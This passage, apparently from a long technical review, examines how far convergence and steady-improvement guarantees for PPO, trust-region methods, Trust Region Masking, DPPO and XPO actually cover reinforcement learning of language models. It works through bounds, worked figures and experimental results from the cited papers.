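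Because the second step has an explicit formula, the proof can follow it exactly and treat the two networks as sources of error. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$ and networks that are wide enough, the result after $T$ rounds is

$$\min_{t\le T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log|\mathcal A| + K^2(2\psi^* + M) + O(1)}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $\psi^*$ measures how far the training samples differ from what the best policy would produce, and $M$ grows with the distance the weights are allowed to move. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $\log|\mathcal A|$ is only 10.4, but the other factors can make the bound large. In an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 5$, weights allowed to move a distance of 1, and each reward between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. Even with $\psi^*$ and the last term set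 to zero, the bound stays above 100 for the first 12,000 rounds, so it is vacuous until then.

### The theorem's method beside PPO for language models

| | Neural PPO-Clip in the theorem | PPO on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | All actions equally likely | A trained model |
| Network | Two layers, with only the input weights trained | Many layers, usually all trained |
| Limit on weights | Projection onto a ball around random starting weights | Usually none |
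| Policy update | Regression on a target policy | Gradient steps on the clipped objective |
| Actions used to fit the policy | Drawn uniformly | Tokens that the model generated |
| Reward | A fixed function | Usually includes a KL penalty that changes with the policy |
| Discount | $\gamma$ below 1 | Usually $\gamma = 1$ |
| Guarantee applies to | The best round | No such guarantee |

The projection lets the weights move a total distance of at most $R$, so in a network $m$ units wide, a typical unit's weights move by at most about $R/\sqrt m$. If $m$ is huge, hardly any unit switches on or off during training, so the output is almost linear in the weights and gradient descent can solve the regression reliably.

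The required width grows as $T^{12}$. For 100 rounds that is $10^{24}$ units, which several other large factors multiply further, whereas a trillion-parameter model has only $10^{12}$ weights. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, and therefore about 17 million times the width. The number of samples per round grows as $T^6$, or $10^{12}$ for 100 rounds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the large width as a limitation and suggest that the result should hold for other networks whose approximation errors are kept small. Their general theorem supports this, since it includes the errors as separate terms, but someone would have to bound those errors for the network in use.

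The theorem assumes random starting weights and a starting policy that chooses every action with equal probability. Starting a language model this way would discard everything it learned in pretraining. The theorem therefore doesn't describe fine-tuning a pretrained model, even though staying close to the starting weights may be more realistic there than when training from scratch.

The uniform start also makes the coverage assumption extreme. The proof assumes a constant $C_\infty$ that bounds how much more often the best policy reaches any situation than the training policies do. In text generation, a situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far. A uniform policy is equally likely to write any of the roughly $10^{450}$ possible 100-token responses, so if the best policy always writes one of them, $C_\infty$ must be about $10^{450}$. The formula for the required width contains the eighth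 power of this constant.

Uniform sampling also rarely selects a sensible token. The current policy still generates the text, but at each position the regression uses a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. If 10 of the 32,000 tokens would make sense there, a random draw finds one of them about once in 3,200 tries. Developers could avoid sampling, because a language model computes a score for every token at once, but they would still need a value estimate for each one. PPO's usual value network gives only one estimate, for the text so far. GRPO has no value network, so it is even further from the method in the proof.

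The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is undefined when $\gamma = 1$. A proof for responses of limited length could probably replace it with the maximum length, but the existing theorem doesn't. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward function with no KL penalty, so its $\pi^*$ is not the optimal policy for the RLHF objective.

The guarantee for the best round is easier to apply in practice, because developers can save the model at intervals and evaluate each version, although their evaluation only estimates the reward in the theorem.

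Huang and colleagues also prove that the last policy converges to the optimum under the original clipped objective, if the policy is stored as a table of probabilities and the advantages are known exactly. It converges because each update raises the probability of sampled actions with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones, so the policy does not get worse in any situation. The update is again mirror descent. The proof gives no convergence rate, and it requires training to sample every action in every situation infinitely often, which is impossible in practice for text.

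### Does the clipping range affect only a constant?

According to Huang and colleagues, the clipping range $\varepsilon$ affects only the constant in the convergence rate, while the step size $\eta$ determines the rate itself. They found this surprising because the corresponding setting in the KL version of PPO does affect the rate. In the clipped version, $\varepsilon$ only changes how many of the $K$ repetitions take effect for each action. The proof uses only the facts that the first repetition always takes effect and that no more than $K$ do, which hold for any positive $\varepsilon$, including an infinite one. The stated bound therefore doesn't contain $\varepsilon$ and would be the same without clipping.

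If the planned number of rounds $T$ is large enough, clipping never happens, because $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$ and the changes within each round therefore shrink as $T$ grows. With $K = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, no probability can reach the clipping limit once $T$ is above about 750, provided the values of the actions in a situation differ by at most 1. If the values differ by as much as 100, the threshold is about 7.5 million.

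Below such a threshold, one step of the proof can fail. That step requires the clipped update to make at least as much progress towards the best policy as a single repetition without clipping. Suppose three actions have values 10, 6 and 0 and probabilities 10%, 50% and 40%, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The first repetition takes the best and worst actions past their clipping limits, so only the middle action gets a second one. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 then reduces the best action's probability from 17.2% to 15.2%. Progress, as the proof measures it, is 0.5, but the proof requires at least 0.6. The problem disappears when $T$ is large enough that nothing is clipped, so it doesn't undermine the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, but the rate is then a result about small steps without clipping.

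The experiments don't settle the question either. Huang and colleagues ran the two-step method on two simplified Atari games, Breakout and Space Invaders, and three small control problems, with five random seeds. They kept mirror descent and the regression, but the policy and value networks shared two trained layers, and the published settings include no projection radius. On Breakout, the two-step method averaged 18.2 points with a standard deviation of 4.0, and ordinary PPO averaged 21.5 with a standard deviation of 19.4. With only five seeds, that difference in averages could easily be due to chance. On LunarLander, a landing task, the two-step method scored 247, 253 and 237 with $K$ set to 2, 5 and 10 repetitions, so the number of repetitions made little difference.

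The paper lists the clipping ranges tried during tuning (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) but doesn't report how the scores varied with them. The Breakout experiments used two repetitions, a step size of 0.005 and a clipping range of 0.3. With these settings, clipping could affect the theorem's update rule only if the values of two actions differed by more than 52, which is unlikely in a game where the average score was 18. The experiments show that the two-step method can learn simple games, but they are weak evidence about clipping.

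### What clipping did in ordinary PPO

Better evidence comes from an older study of simulated robots, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). It lists nine details in the standard PPO software that the original PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out. They include rescaling rewards, clipping the value network's predictions, starting the networks from specially scaled weights and gradually lowering the learning rate. The researchers ran PPO and TRPO with and without such details, and also ran PPO without its clipped objective. Each entry in the table is the average reward over at least 80 training runs.

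| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Adding the details changed the results by up to 557, 421 and 444 points on the three tasks, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed them by at most 242, 99 and 224. So a convergence theorem for the clipped objective alone leaves out much of what made PPO work on these tasks.

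Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping makes little difference to the reward. That is fair for Humanoid, but on Walker2d the version without clipping scored 13% lower, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The comparison also favored the unclipped version, because the researchers searched for its best combination of extra implementation details but used the standard combination for PPO.

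Learning rates could explain the apparent conflict between their result and the original PPO experiments, in which training without clipping or a penalty did worse than a random policy on average. After tuning, the unclipped version used policy learning rates five to eight times smaller than PPO's. Small steps can keep each policy close to the previous one without clipping, as they do in the theorem. But they can also slow training, so a setting that affects only a constant can still matter a great deal to someone with a limited budget.

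Clipping does not put a hard limit on the probability ratios. Engstrom and colleagues point out that it has no effect on the first gradient step of each round, because the new and old policies are still identical and every ratio is 1. The objective does not limit the size of this step, and a large enough step can move the ratios far outside the clipping range.

Their measurements on Humanoid are consistent with this. The largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit of 1.2, both with and without the extra details, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed below 0.07, the limit they set for TRPO. With the details, the divergence peaked about halfway through training and then fell, whereas without them it tended to rise. Well-tuned PPO kept its average policy changes small on this task, but that depended on the optimiser and its settings as well as on the clipped objective.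 The argument about the first step also applies to language models, because it depends only on the objective, but the figures don't transfer, because they come from small networks with 64 units per layer.

### A faster rate for a different policy gradient

The KL penalty that Neural PPO-Clip leaves out can make convergence much faster. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse RLHF with a modified natural policy gradient, a method that scales each step according to its effect on the policy's probabilities instead of on the parameters. Ignoring constants, their bound on the shortfall in true reward after $t$ steps is

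$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^t + \frac{e^{-t}}{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ maximises the true reward without a penalty, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $d_R$ is the number of reward features. The first term is the cost of staying near the reference model, and the second comes from having limited data. More training reduces neither of them. The third term is the remaining error in fitting the reward, and the last is the error in optimising the policy.

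With $\beta = 0.1$, the last term falls below 0.001 after 10 steps. With 10,000 comparisons, the third term takes about 69,000 steps to fall that far. The corresponding term for DPO trained by gradient descent, $\frac1\beta(1-\frac{\beta}{n})^t$, takes about 920,000. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they don't predict how long real training takes, but they suggest that optimising the policy is easier than the rest of training.

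That conclusion depends on a very simple model, in which the reward is linear in fixed features and the policy is log-linear, meaning that a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. A language model produces its responses token by token, from features that change during training. The method's objective is closer to RLHF's than Neural PPO-Clip's is, but the method has no clipping, so the theorem does not apply to PPO.

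### How far training falls short of the optimum

If policy optimisation were that easy in practice, trained language models would end up close to the best policy for their reward model, as many theorems about RLHF and DPO assume they do. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, tested this assumption by estimating the largest reward gain possible at each KL divergence from the starting model.

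They first prove that the best policy's gain in reward over the reference model is exactly

$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

In the first section's example with even odds and $\beta = 1$, the two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120, and the reward rises by their sum, from 0.5 to 0.731. The researchers estimated the gain for a language model without training the best policy. They sampled 10,000 responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them and weighted each in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. The weighted average reward estimates the best policy's average reward, and the same weights give its KL divergence. Repeating the calculation for different values of $\beta$ traces the whole limit.

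They then compared this limit with PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N, which generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. The two tasks were making Zephyr-7B respond safely to harmful prompts and writing TL;DR summaries with Pythia-1B. They tried 13 to 18 combinations of settings for each training method on each task. The table gives each method's largest reward gain within the range of KL divergences for which they estimated the limit, with its share of the limit in brackets.

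| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |
| DPO | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

The shares don't measure the gap at equal divergence, because a method may reach its largest gain at a lower divergence, where the limit is also lower. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that all three training methods were also well below the limit at every divergence they tested. The PPO figure for summaries may be too high, because the two runs with the largest gains were so noisy that the main comparison leaves them out. The next best run reached a gain of 0.187, or 48% of the limit. The ranking of PPO and GRPO is also uncertain, because repeated runs with five seeds gave PPO the larger area under the curve of reward against divergence on both tasks.

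The limit is less certain at high divergences. The calculation only reweights the 10,000 samples, so its KL estimate cannot exceed $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2, and the range for the safety task ends at 9.14. Near that end, almost all of the weight is on the single best sample, which is also what best-of-N returns when $N$ is 10,000. The close match between best-of-N and the limit there is therefore partly a result of how the limit is estimated. The researchers found that using too few samples makes the limit look too low, so the trained models may fall further short of the true limit than the table shows.

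The experiment doesn't show why training falls short. The optimisation may be incomplete, or the network may be unable to represent the best policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the training methods sample too few responses per prompt. Their GRPO runs sampled between 4 and 64, and a group of 16 has a 0.16% chance of including a response that ranks in the top 1 in 10,000. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so larger models and longer training may come closer to the limit. In these runs, though, training did not reach the policy described by a theorem that assumes exact optimisation.

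A smaller gain in the reward model's score is not necessarily worse for users. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that errors in the reward model affect the optimal policy exponentially. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its weight in that policy by about 148. A method that stops short of the optimum may exploit such errors less than one that reaches it.

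## Does any guarantee of steady improvement survive in long responses?

A guarantee survives in principle, but for responses of thousands of tokens it covers only updates far smaller than the ones developers make. Trust Region Masking is the most direct attempt to repair the guarantee. In its own example, it makes the classical error bound about 400 times smaller, but the new bound is still four times the largest possible reward.

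### Estimating improvement from old samples

The policy that generated the training responses is called the rollout policy, $\pi_{\text{roll}}$. Developers want to know whether an updated policy $\pi$ earns more reward before they generate anything with it, and they can find out by reweighting the old responses. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy. For responses of $T$ tokens with reward $R$, the change in expected reward is exactly

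$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{roll}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{roll}}\big[R\,(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T - 1)\big]$$

A product of thousands of ratios makes a very noisy estimate, so trust-region methods use a sum instead, called the surrogate:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{roll}}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t - 1)\Big]$$

The sum of the tokens' relative changes in probability is close to the product of their probability ratios minus one when the changes are small and the response is short. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the sum is 1.0 and the product minus one is 1.7. If each of 4,096 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the sum is 4.1 and the product minus one is 59.

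A trust region is the set of policies for which the surrogate is accurate enough to rely on. To bound the surrogate's error, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The argument below assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

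1. The surrogate correctly counts the effect of changing one token at a time. Its error at position $t$ comes from new choices made there after the earlier text has already changed.
2. The new choices at position $t$ change the expected reward by at most $2\varepsilon$.
3. The distributions of the earlier text differ by at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$ in total variation.
4. Together these limit the error at position $t$ to $4(t-1)\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of 2 comes from comparing averages under two distributions.
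5. Adding up all the positions gives $2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$.

Pinsker's inequality relates the two measures of distance by $\varepsilon^2 \le \delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence in any context. The error is therefore at most $T(T-1)\delta$. With $\delta = 0.0001$, this bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens, 99.9 for 1,000 and 1,677 for 4,096. The true reward can't change by more than 1, so the last two bounds are vacuous.

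### What TRPO proved and what it ran

In each round, the algorithm in the TRPO proof chooses the policy that maximises the surrogate minus a bound on the surrogate's error. The old policy scores zero on this measure, so the policy it chooses scores at least zero, and its true performance can't be lower than the old policy's.

The version that Schulman and colleagues ran capped the average KL divergence at 0.01, used sampled estimates, and solved each update approximately. They chose a cap over a smaller penalty partly because a good penalty strength was hard to find. They could test a cap on the largest divergence only on cart-pole, a pole-balancing task with a six-parameter policy. The two caps had similar effects there, though the policy learned somewhat more slowly with the cap on the largest divergence. Results from such a small policy are weak evidence about language models.

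*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) showed that capping the average divergence limits how much performance one update can lose. The old policy satisfies the cap and has an estimated gain of zero, so the chosen update has an estimated gain of at least zero, and its true gain can be below zero by at most the error bound. *Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the same reasoning. This guarantee still allows every update in a sequence to lose a little performance.

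PPO is further from the theorem. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that PPO's clipped objective doesn't define a formal trust region, although PPO fits the mirror learning framework, which has its own improvement guarantee. Like the convergence proofs for PPO, that guarantee assumes idealised updates.

Researchers still cite the TRPO bound for new methods. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound with the largest divergence over all prompts but, like TRPO, constrains an average over samples. It also treats a whole response as one action, which removes the growth with length because there are no earlier tokens to change and the surrogate is exact. But the ratio for a response is now the product of all its token ratios, about 60 in the 4,096-token example above, so long responses make the estimate noisy instead.

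### One set of weights, two policies

The TRPO proof also assumes that training starts from the rollout policy. In language model training, the policy being trained usually differs from the rollout policy before the first step. Developers generate responses with a fast inference program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training program, such as FSDP. The two programs add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities.

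The differences can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A rounding error can change which experts a model uses. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs' outputs on large sets of responses. In an ordinary dense model, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were extreme, and a major cause was that the two programs used different experts. Reweighting every token exactly would correct for the mismatch on average, but in a trained mixture-of-experts model it made the paper's bound on the gradient's error more than 20 times larger than with no reweighting.

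Staleness also creates a difference, because large systems often keep generating responses with old weights while training continues, and they commonly use each batch for several updates.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the software. The researchers built VeXact, an inference program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, and compared it with vLLM on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both runs used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes one update per batch and doesn't clip.

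| | Training reward | Score on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact, level reached | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Only the inference program differed between the runs, so the mismatch caused the decline. The VeXact run also stayed stable without a trust region, which suggests that trust-region methods are partly fixing a software problem in practice.

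Mismatch between the training and inference programs weakens the improvement theorem in two ways. First, the error bound is no longer zero at the policy that training starts from, and smaller steps can't remove this initial gap. Second, the theorem applies to the policy as the training program computes it, but users receive responses from the inference program. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the VeXact researchers recomputed the probabilities of earlier tokens after each of the first ten updates. With vLLM, 17.3% had moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

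### Trust Region Masking

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, December 2025, later revised) addresses both the length of responses and the mismatch. It offers tighter bounds and a rule for discarding responses.

The main improvement is to the third step of the proof above. Adding up $(t-1)\varepsilon$ overstates how much the earlier text changes. KL divergences also add up along a response, but applying Pinsker's inequality after the addition gives $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$, which grows only as a square root. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the old limit on the change after 4,095 tokens is 29, although total variation can never exceed 1. The new limit is 0.45. For small divergences, the error bound becomes

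$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,T^{3/2}\,\delta$$

Another bound, which Li and colleagues call "mixed", is $4T\varepsilon D_{\text{seq}}$, where $D_{\text{seq}}$ is the total variation distance between the policies' distributions over whole responses. The bound is smaller when the policies disagree at only a few tokens. The table gives the bounds for 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$.

| Bound | Error at most |
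|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 |
| Classical, with each distance capped at 1 | 113.8 |
| $\tfrac43 T^{3/2}\delta$ | 35.0 |
| Mixed, using KL divergence | 8.2 |
| Mixed, using total variation | 4.1 |

Both mixed bounds also assume that the KL divergence of a whole response is 0.01, so the average token's divergence is about 40 times smaller than the maximum. The last bound further assumes that $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $D_{\text{seq}} = 0.05$. Another version replaces some of the maxima with averages at each position, but it still has to use the largest divergence to bound changes in the rest of the response.

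Before each update, the algorithm computes the KL divergence between the rollout policy and the current policy at every token. If the divergence at any token exceeds the threshold, the algorithm excludes the whole response from the gradient. Li and colleagues argue that removing only that token is not enough, because the two policies still differ there and the error carries through the rest of the response.

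### Is the bound non-vacuous?

Li and colleagues describe the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of steady improvement for long responses, but the tightest bound they illustrate, 4.1, is vacuous when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their assumption that $D_{\text{seq}} = 0.05$ already implies that expected reward can't change by more than 0.05 in either direction. The surrogate would have to increase by more than 4.1 to certify any improvement within that range.

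The bound $\tfrac43 T^{3/2}\delta$ falls below 1 if responses are short enough or updates are small enough. At a divergence of 0.0001, responses can be up to about 380 tokens long. At 4,096 tokens, the divergence must be below about 0.000003. But a bound just under 1 is of little use, because the estimated gain must exceed the bound to guarantee improvement. At a divergence of 0.0001, an estimated gain of 0.01 is enough only for responses of up to about 17 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, a gain of 0.001 is enough only if the divergence is below about 3 in a billion.

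Software mismatch alone can exceed these limits. Yu and colleagues put the resolution of their stored log-probabilities at 0.005. If the two programs' log-probabilities typically differ by that much in some context, the KL divergence there is about 0.0000125, which is four times the limit for a 4,096-token response.

The experiments used a threshold of 0.05, which is 500 times the divergence in the illustration. The simplified formula doesn't apply to divergences this large. The full version caps each distance at 1:

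$$4\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big(1,\sqrt{\frac{(t-1)\,\delta}{2}}\Big)$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the cap takes effect from the 41st token, and the bound for 4,096 tokens is about 2,582. The bound stays below 1 only for responses of up to 6 tokens.

### A condition on every reachable context

Even a small bound would apply only if the divergence stayed below the threshold in every context the policies could reach, and the algorithm checks only the contexts in the sampled responses. In a remark on their theorem, Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking doesn't solve this problem. The mask discards a response only if the condition has failed, and the error bound doesn't apply when the condition fails. Discarding even a few responses can also make the objective very different from the full one.

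Li and colleagues also use masking to test the condition and to reduce noise in the gradient. The test can refute the condition much more easily than confirm it. If 0.5% of responses contained a violation, a batch of 512 would still have an 8% chance of showing none. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the algorithm accepts more than 70% of responses, but a single rejected response shows that the condition fails. The test also runs before the update, so it doesn't check the policy that the update produces.

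Their appendix offers a guarantee without the condition:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{roll}}) \;\ge\; L_{\text{masked}} - B - r - D_{\text{seq}}$$

Here $L_{\text{masked}}$ is the surrogate on accepted responses, $B$ bounds its error and $r$ is the share of responses rejected. Li and colleagues note that a positive right-hand side would guarantee improvement, but it can never be positive. The reward from accepted responses can rise by at most $D_{\text{seq}}$, so $L_{\text{masked}} - B$ can't exceed $D_{\text{seq}}$. The right-hand side also subtracts $D_{\text{seq}}$ and $r$, so it is at most $-r$. The inequality can therefore only limit how much an update loses.

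### Discarding responses in practice

Li and colleagues tested masking by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO. They generated responses with vLLM, trained with FSDP, and measured accuracy on AIME 2025 over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Less stable than reweighting tokens without clipping |
| Discard if any token's KL exceeds 0.05 | Stable, with improving scores |
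| Discard if the response's average KL exceeds 0.001 | Stable, with improving scores |
| Discard if any token's KL exceeds 0.1 | Fails |
| Discard if the average exceeds 0.002 | Fails |
| Both of the looser rules together | Stable |

Discarding mismatched responses clearly helped in this setting, but the theorem doesn't explain which discarding rules worked. For 4,096-token responses, the bound is about 2,582 at the threshold that worked and 3,657 at the one that failed. The rule based on averages also worked, although Li and colleagues prove that a small average divergence doesn't limit the largest one.

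The paper's explanation of why clipping fails is also incomplete. PPO doesn't clip a token that has a high ratio and a negative advantage. If such a token has probability 0.001 in the inference program and 0.9 in the training program, its ratio is 900, so it can dominate the gradient. (The paper's example reverses these probabilities, which gives a ratio of about 0.001.) But reweighting without clipping includes the same term, and it was more stable. Clipping removes the large positive terms and keeps the large negative ones, and this imbalance may make training less stable.

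The VeXact experiments give further evidence for discarding whole responses. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and no correction for the mismatch, it eventually fell to about 0.4 or nearly zero, depending on which program supplied the old probabilities. Rejecting responses with a large total mismatch helped, and adding a cap on the weights of individual tokens brought training close to the VeXact result. Training for *P1-VL* (2026), a model for physics problems with images, uses a similar rule for whole responses.

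Masking rejects long responses more often than short ones, so the algorithm learns less from long chains of reasoning. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the algorithm accepts 95% of 500-token responses and 66% of 4,096-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that score a response by a weighted average over its tokens, which removes most of the bias against long responses but makes the guarantee looser.

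### Measuring divergence token by token

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026) introduces divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO). Like PPO, DPPO applies its clipping test to each token separately, but the test uses how much probability has moved instead of the ratio of the token's new and old probabilities.

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | PPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | Probability moved | DPPO, threshold 0.15 |
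|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Blocks further increase | 0.0099 | Allows it |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows further decrease | 0.19 | Blocks it |

DPPO blocks an update only if it would push the token further from the rollout policy. Most of the large experiments with this measure used a threshold of 0.2, which would allow both changes in the table.

The method uses only the sampled token to estimate the divergence, so it can underestimate it but never overestimate it. If that token's probability stays at 0.5 while the remaining probability moves to entirely different tokens, the estimate is 0 and the true total variation is 0.5. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens is more accurate, but it performed about the same.

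Qi and colleagues prove two bounds on improvement, neither of which covers the updates that DPPO allows. For rewards of at most 1 in absolute size,

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{roll}}) \ge L(\pi) - 2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2, \qquad J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{roll}}) \ge L(\pi) - 4\bar D$$

where $\bar D$ is the total variation summed over a response's tokens and averaged over responses. The second bound avoids the growth with $T^2$, and the paper recommends it for long responses. But it can't certify improvement for any update, because the surrogate is never larger than $2\bar D$ and the penalty is $4\bar D$. It doesn't add a useful limit on losses either. A lemma in the same proof implies that expected reward can't change by more than $2\bar D$, which is always at least as strong.

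The first bound can certify improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(T-1)$. The largest runs allowed responses of 16,384 tokens, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.00006. The threshold of 0.2 is more than 3,000 times as large, and DPPO doesn't enforce it as a hard limit, since it only removes selected tokens from the gradient.

The experimental results are much stronger than the theory. In one test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but methods without a trust region collapsed, even with a learning rate around one in a million. A version of DPPO also collapsed when it measured divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those recorded during generation.

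The researchers then looked for the smallest change that would stabilise an unconstrained method. Blocking updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rated response by 0.5 or more was enough, and these made up at most 0.5% of updates. Blocking only decreases of 0.8 or more didn't prevent the collapse. This is good evidence that a few extreme updates cause much of the instability. A constraint far weaker than the theorem's was enough to stop them.

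DPPO also finished ahead of GRPO with clipping in all five large experiments, four of them on 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. In a separate experiment that helps explain DPPO's speed, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster when the researchers removed clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. The tokens that clipping affected most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", which matter in a chain of reasoning.

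Researchers disagree about the best remedy for mismatch. Qi and colleagues found that capping large token weights made training collapse sooner, whereas the VeXact researchers found that capping helped when combined with rejecting whole responses. Yu and colleagues' cap, which is tighter for tokens the model is confident about, had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as a problem that grows with noisy gradients during training, and reports that training was stable when the learning rate was lowered as responses suddenly became longer. Since different changes can all prevent collapse, stable training with one of them is weak evidence for the trust-region theorem.

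Even a perfect guarantee of steady improvement in a learned reward would not rule out overoptimization. Qi and colleagues also used DPPO to train a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward. Between steps 150 and 450, the reward rose from 51.3 to 70.3, while scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell. They reported the benchmark result from step 150, a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO.

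## What is lost when a provable algorithm is simplified so that it can be run?

The simplified version usually loses the guarantee, even when it works well. Several papers contain two algorithms, one for the theorem and one for the experiments. The experimental version keeps the broad idea, such as collecting fresh comparisons during training, but replaces steps that the proof relies on. Few experiments vary those steps separately. In those that do, benchmark scores have changed by only about two points, which chance could explain.

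### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

Online DPO compares responses from the current policy, so it learns nothing about responses that the policy never produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can prevent progress for many rounds. In their example, response A has a reward of 1 and response B has a reward of 0.5, but the reference model almost always produces B. Comparing B with itself gives DPO no information, so the policy may not improve. If $\beta = 0.01$ and the reference model produces A once in about 268,000 responses, the chance that online DPO makes no progress in 134,000 rounds is roughly 37% or more.

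Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss, which is summed here over all comparisons so far:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\sum_i \log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

The responses $\tilde y_i$ come from the reference model. Minimising the new term makes them less likely, which is the opposite of what a supervised loss would do.

The term makes the policy optimistic about untried responses. For the best policy, $r - \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every response to a prompt and equals the highest penalized reward available for that prompt. If two policies fit the comparisons equally well, the one that gives the reference responses less probability therefore implies that there are better responses elsewhere. XPO chooses that policy, and the next comparisons test whether those better responses exist. In the example, the class contains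 only the reference model and the best policy, so XPO switches to the best policy after a single comparison of B with itself.

The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry choices, a class that contains the best policy, and exact minimisation of the loss. It also assumes that no policy in the class changes a response's log-probability by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$. After $T$ rounds of one comparison each, the best policy so far has a shortfall in penalized reward of at most the order of

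$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

Coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, measures how well the best possible dataset could cover every policy in the class. In the example it is at most 2, because an even mix of the two policies covers both. The reference model's own data would give a coefficient of about 268,000.

Coverability may not be small for a language model. The limit on log-probabilities allows it to be as large as $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, which is 22,026 for $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the class contains every policy within the limit and each response is very rare, as in long texts, coverability reaches that value and the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ returns.

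| | XPO in the theorem | XPO as run |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | As many as the desired accuracy requires | 3 |
| Comparisons per round | 1 | A large batch |
| Source of the second response | The reference model | The current policy |
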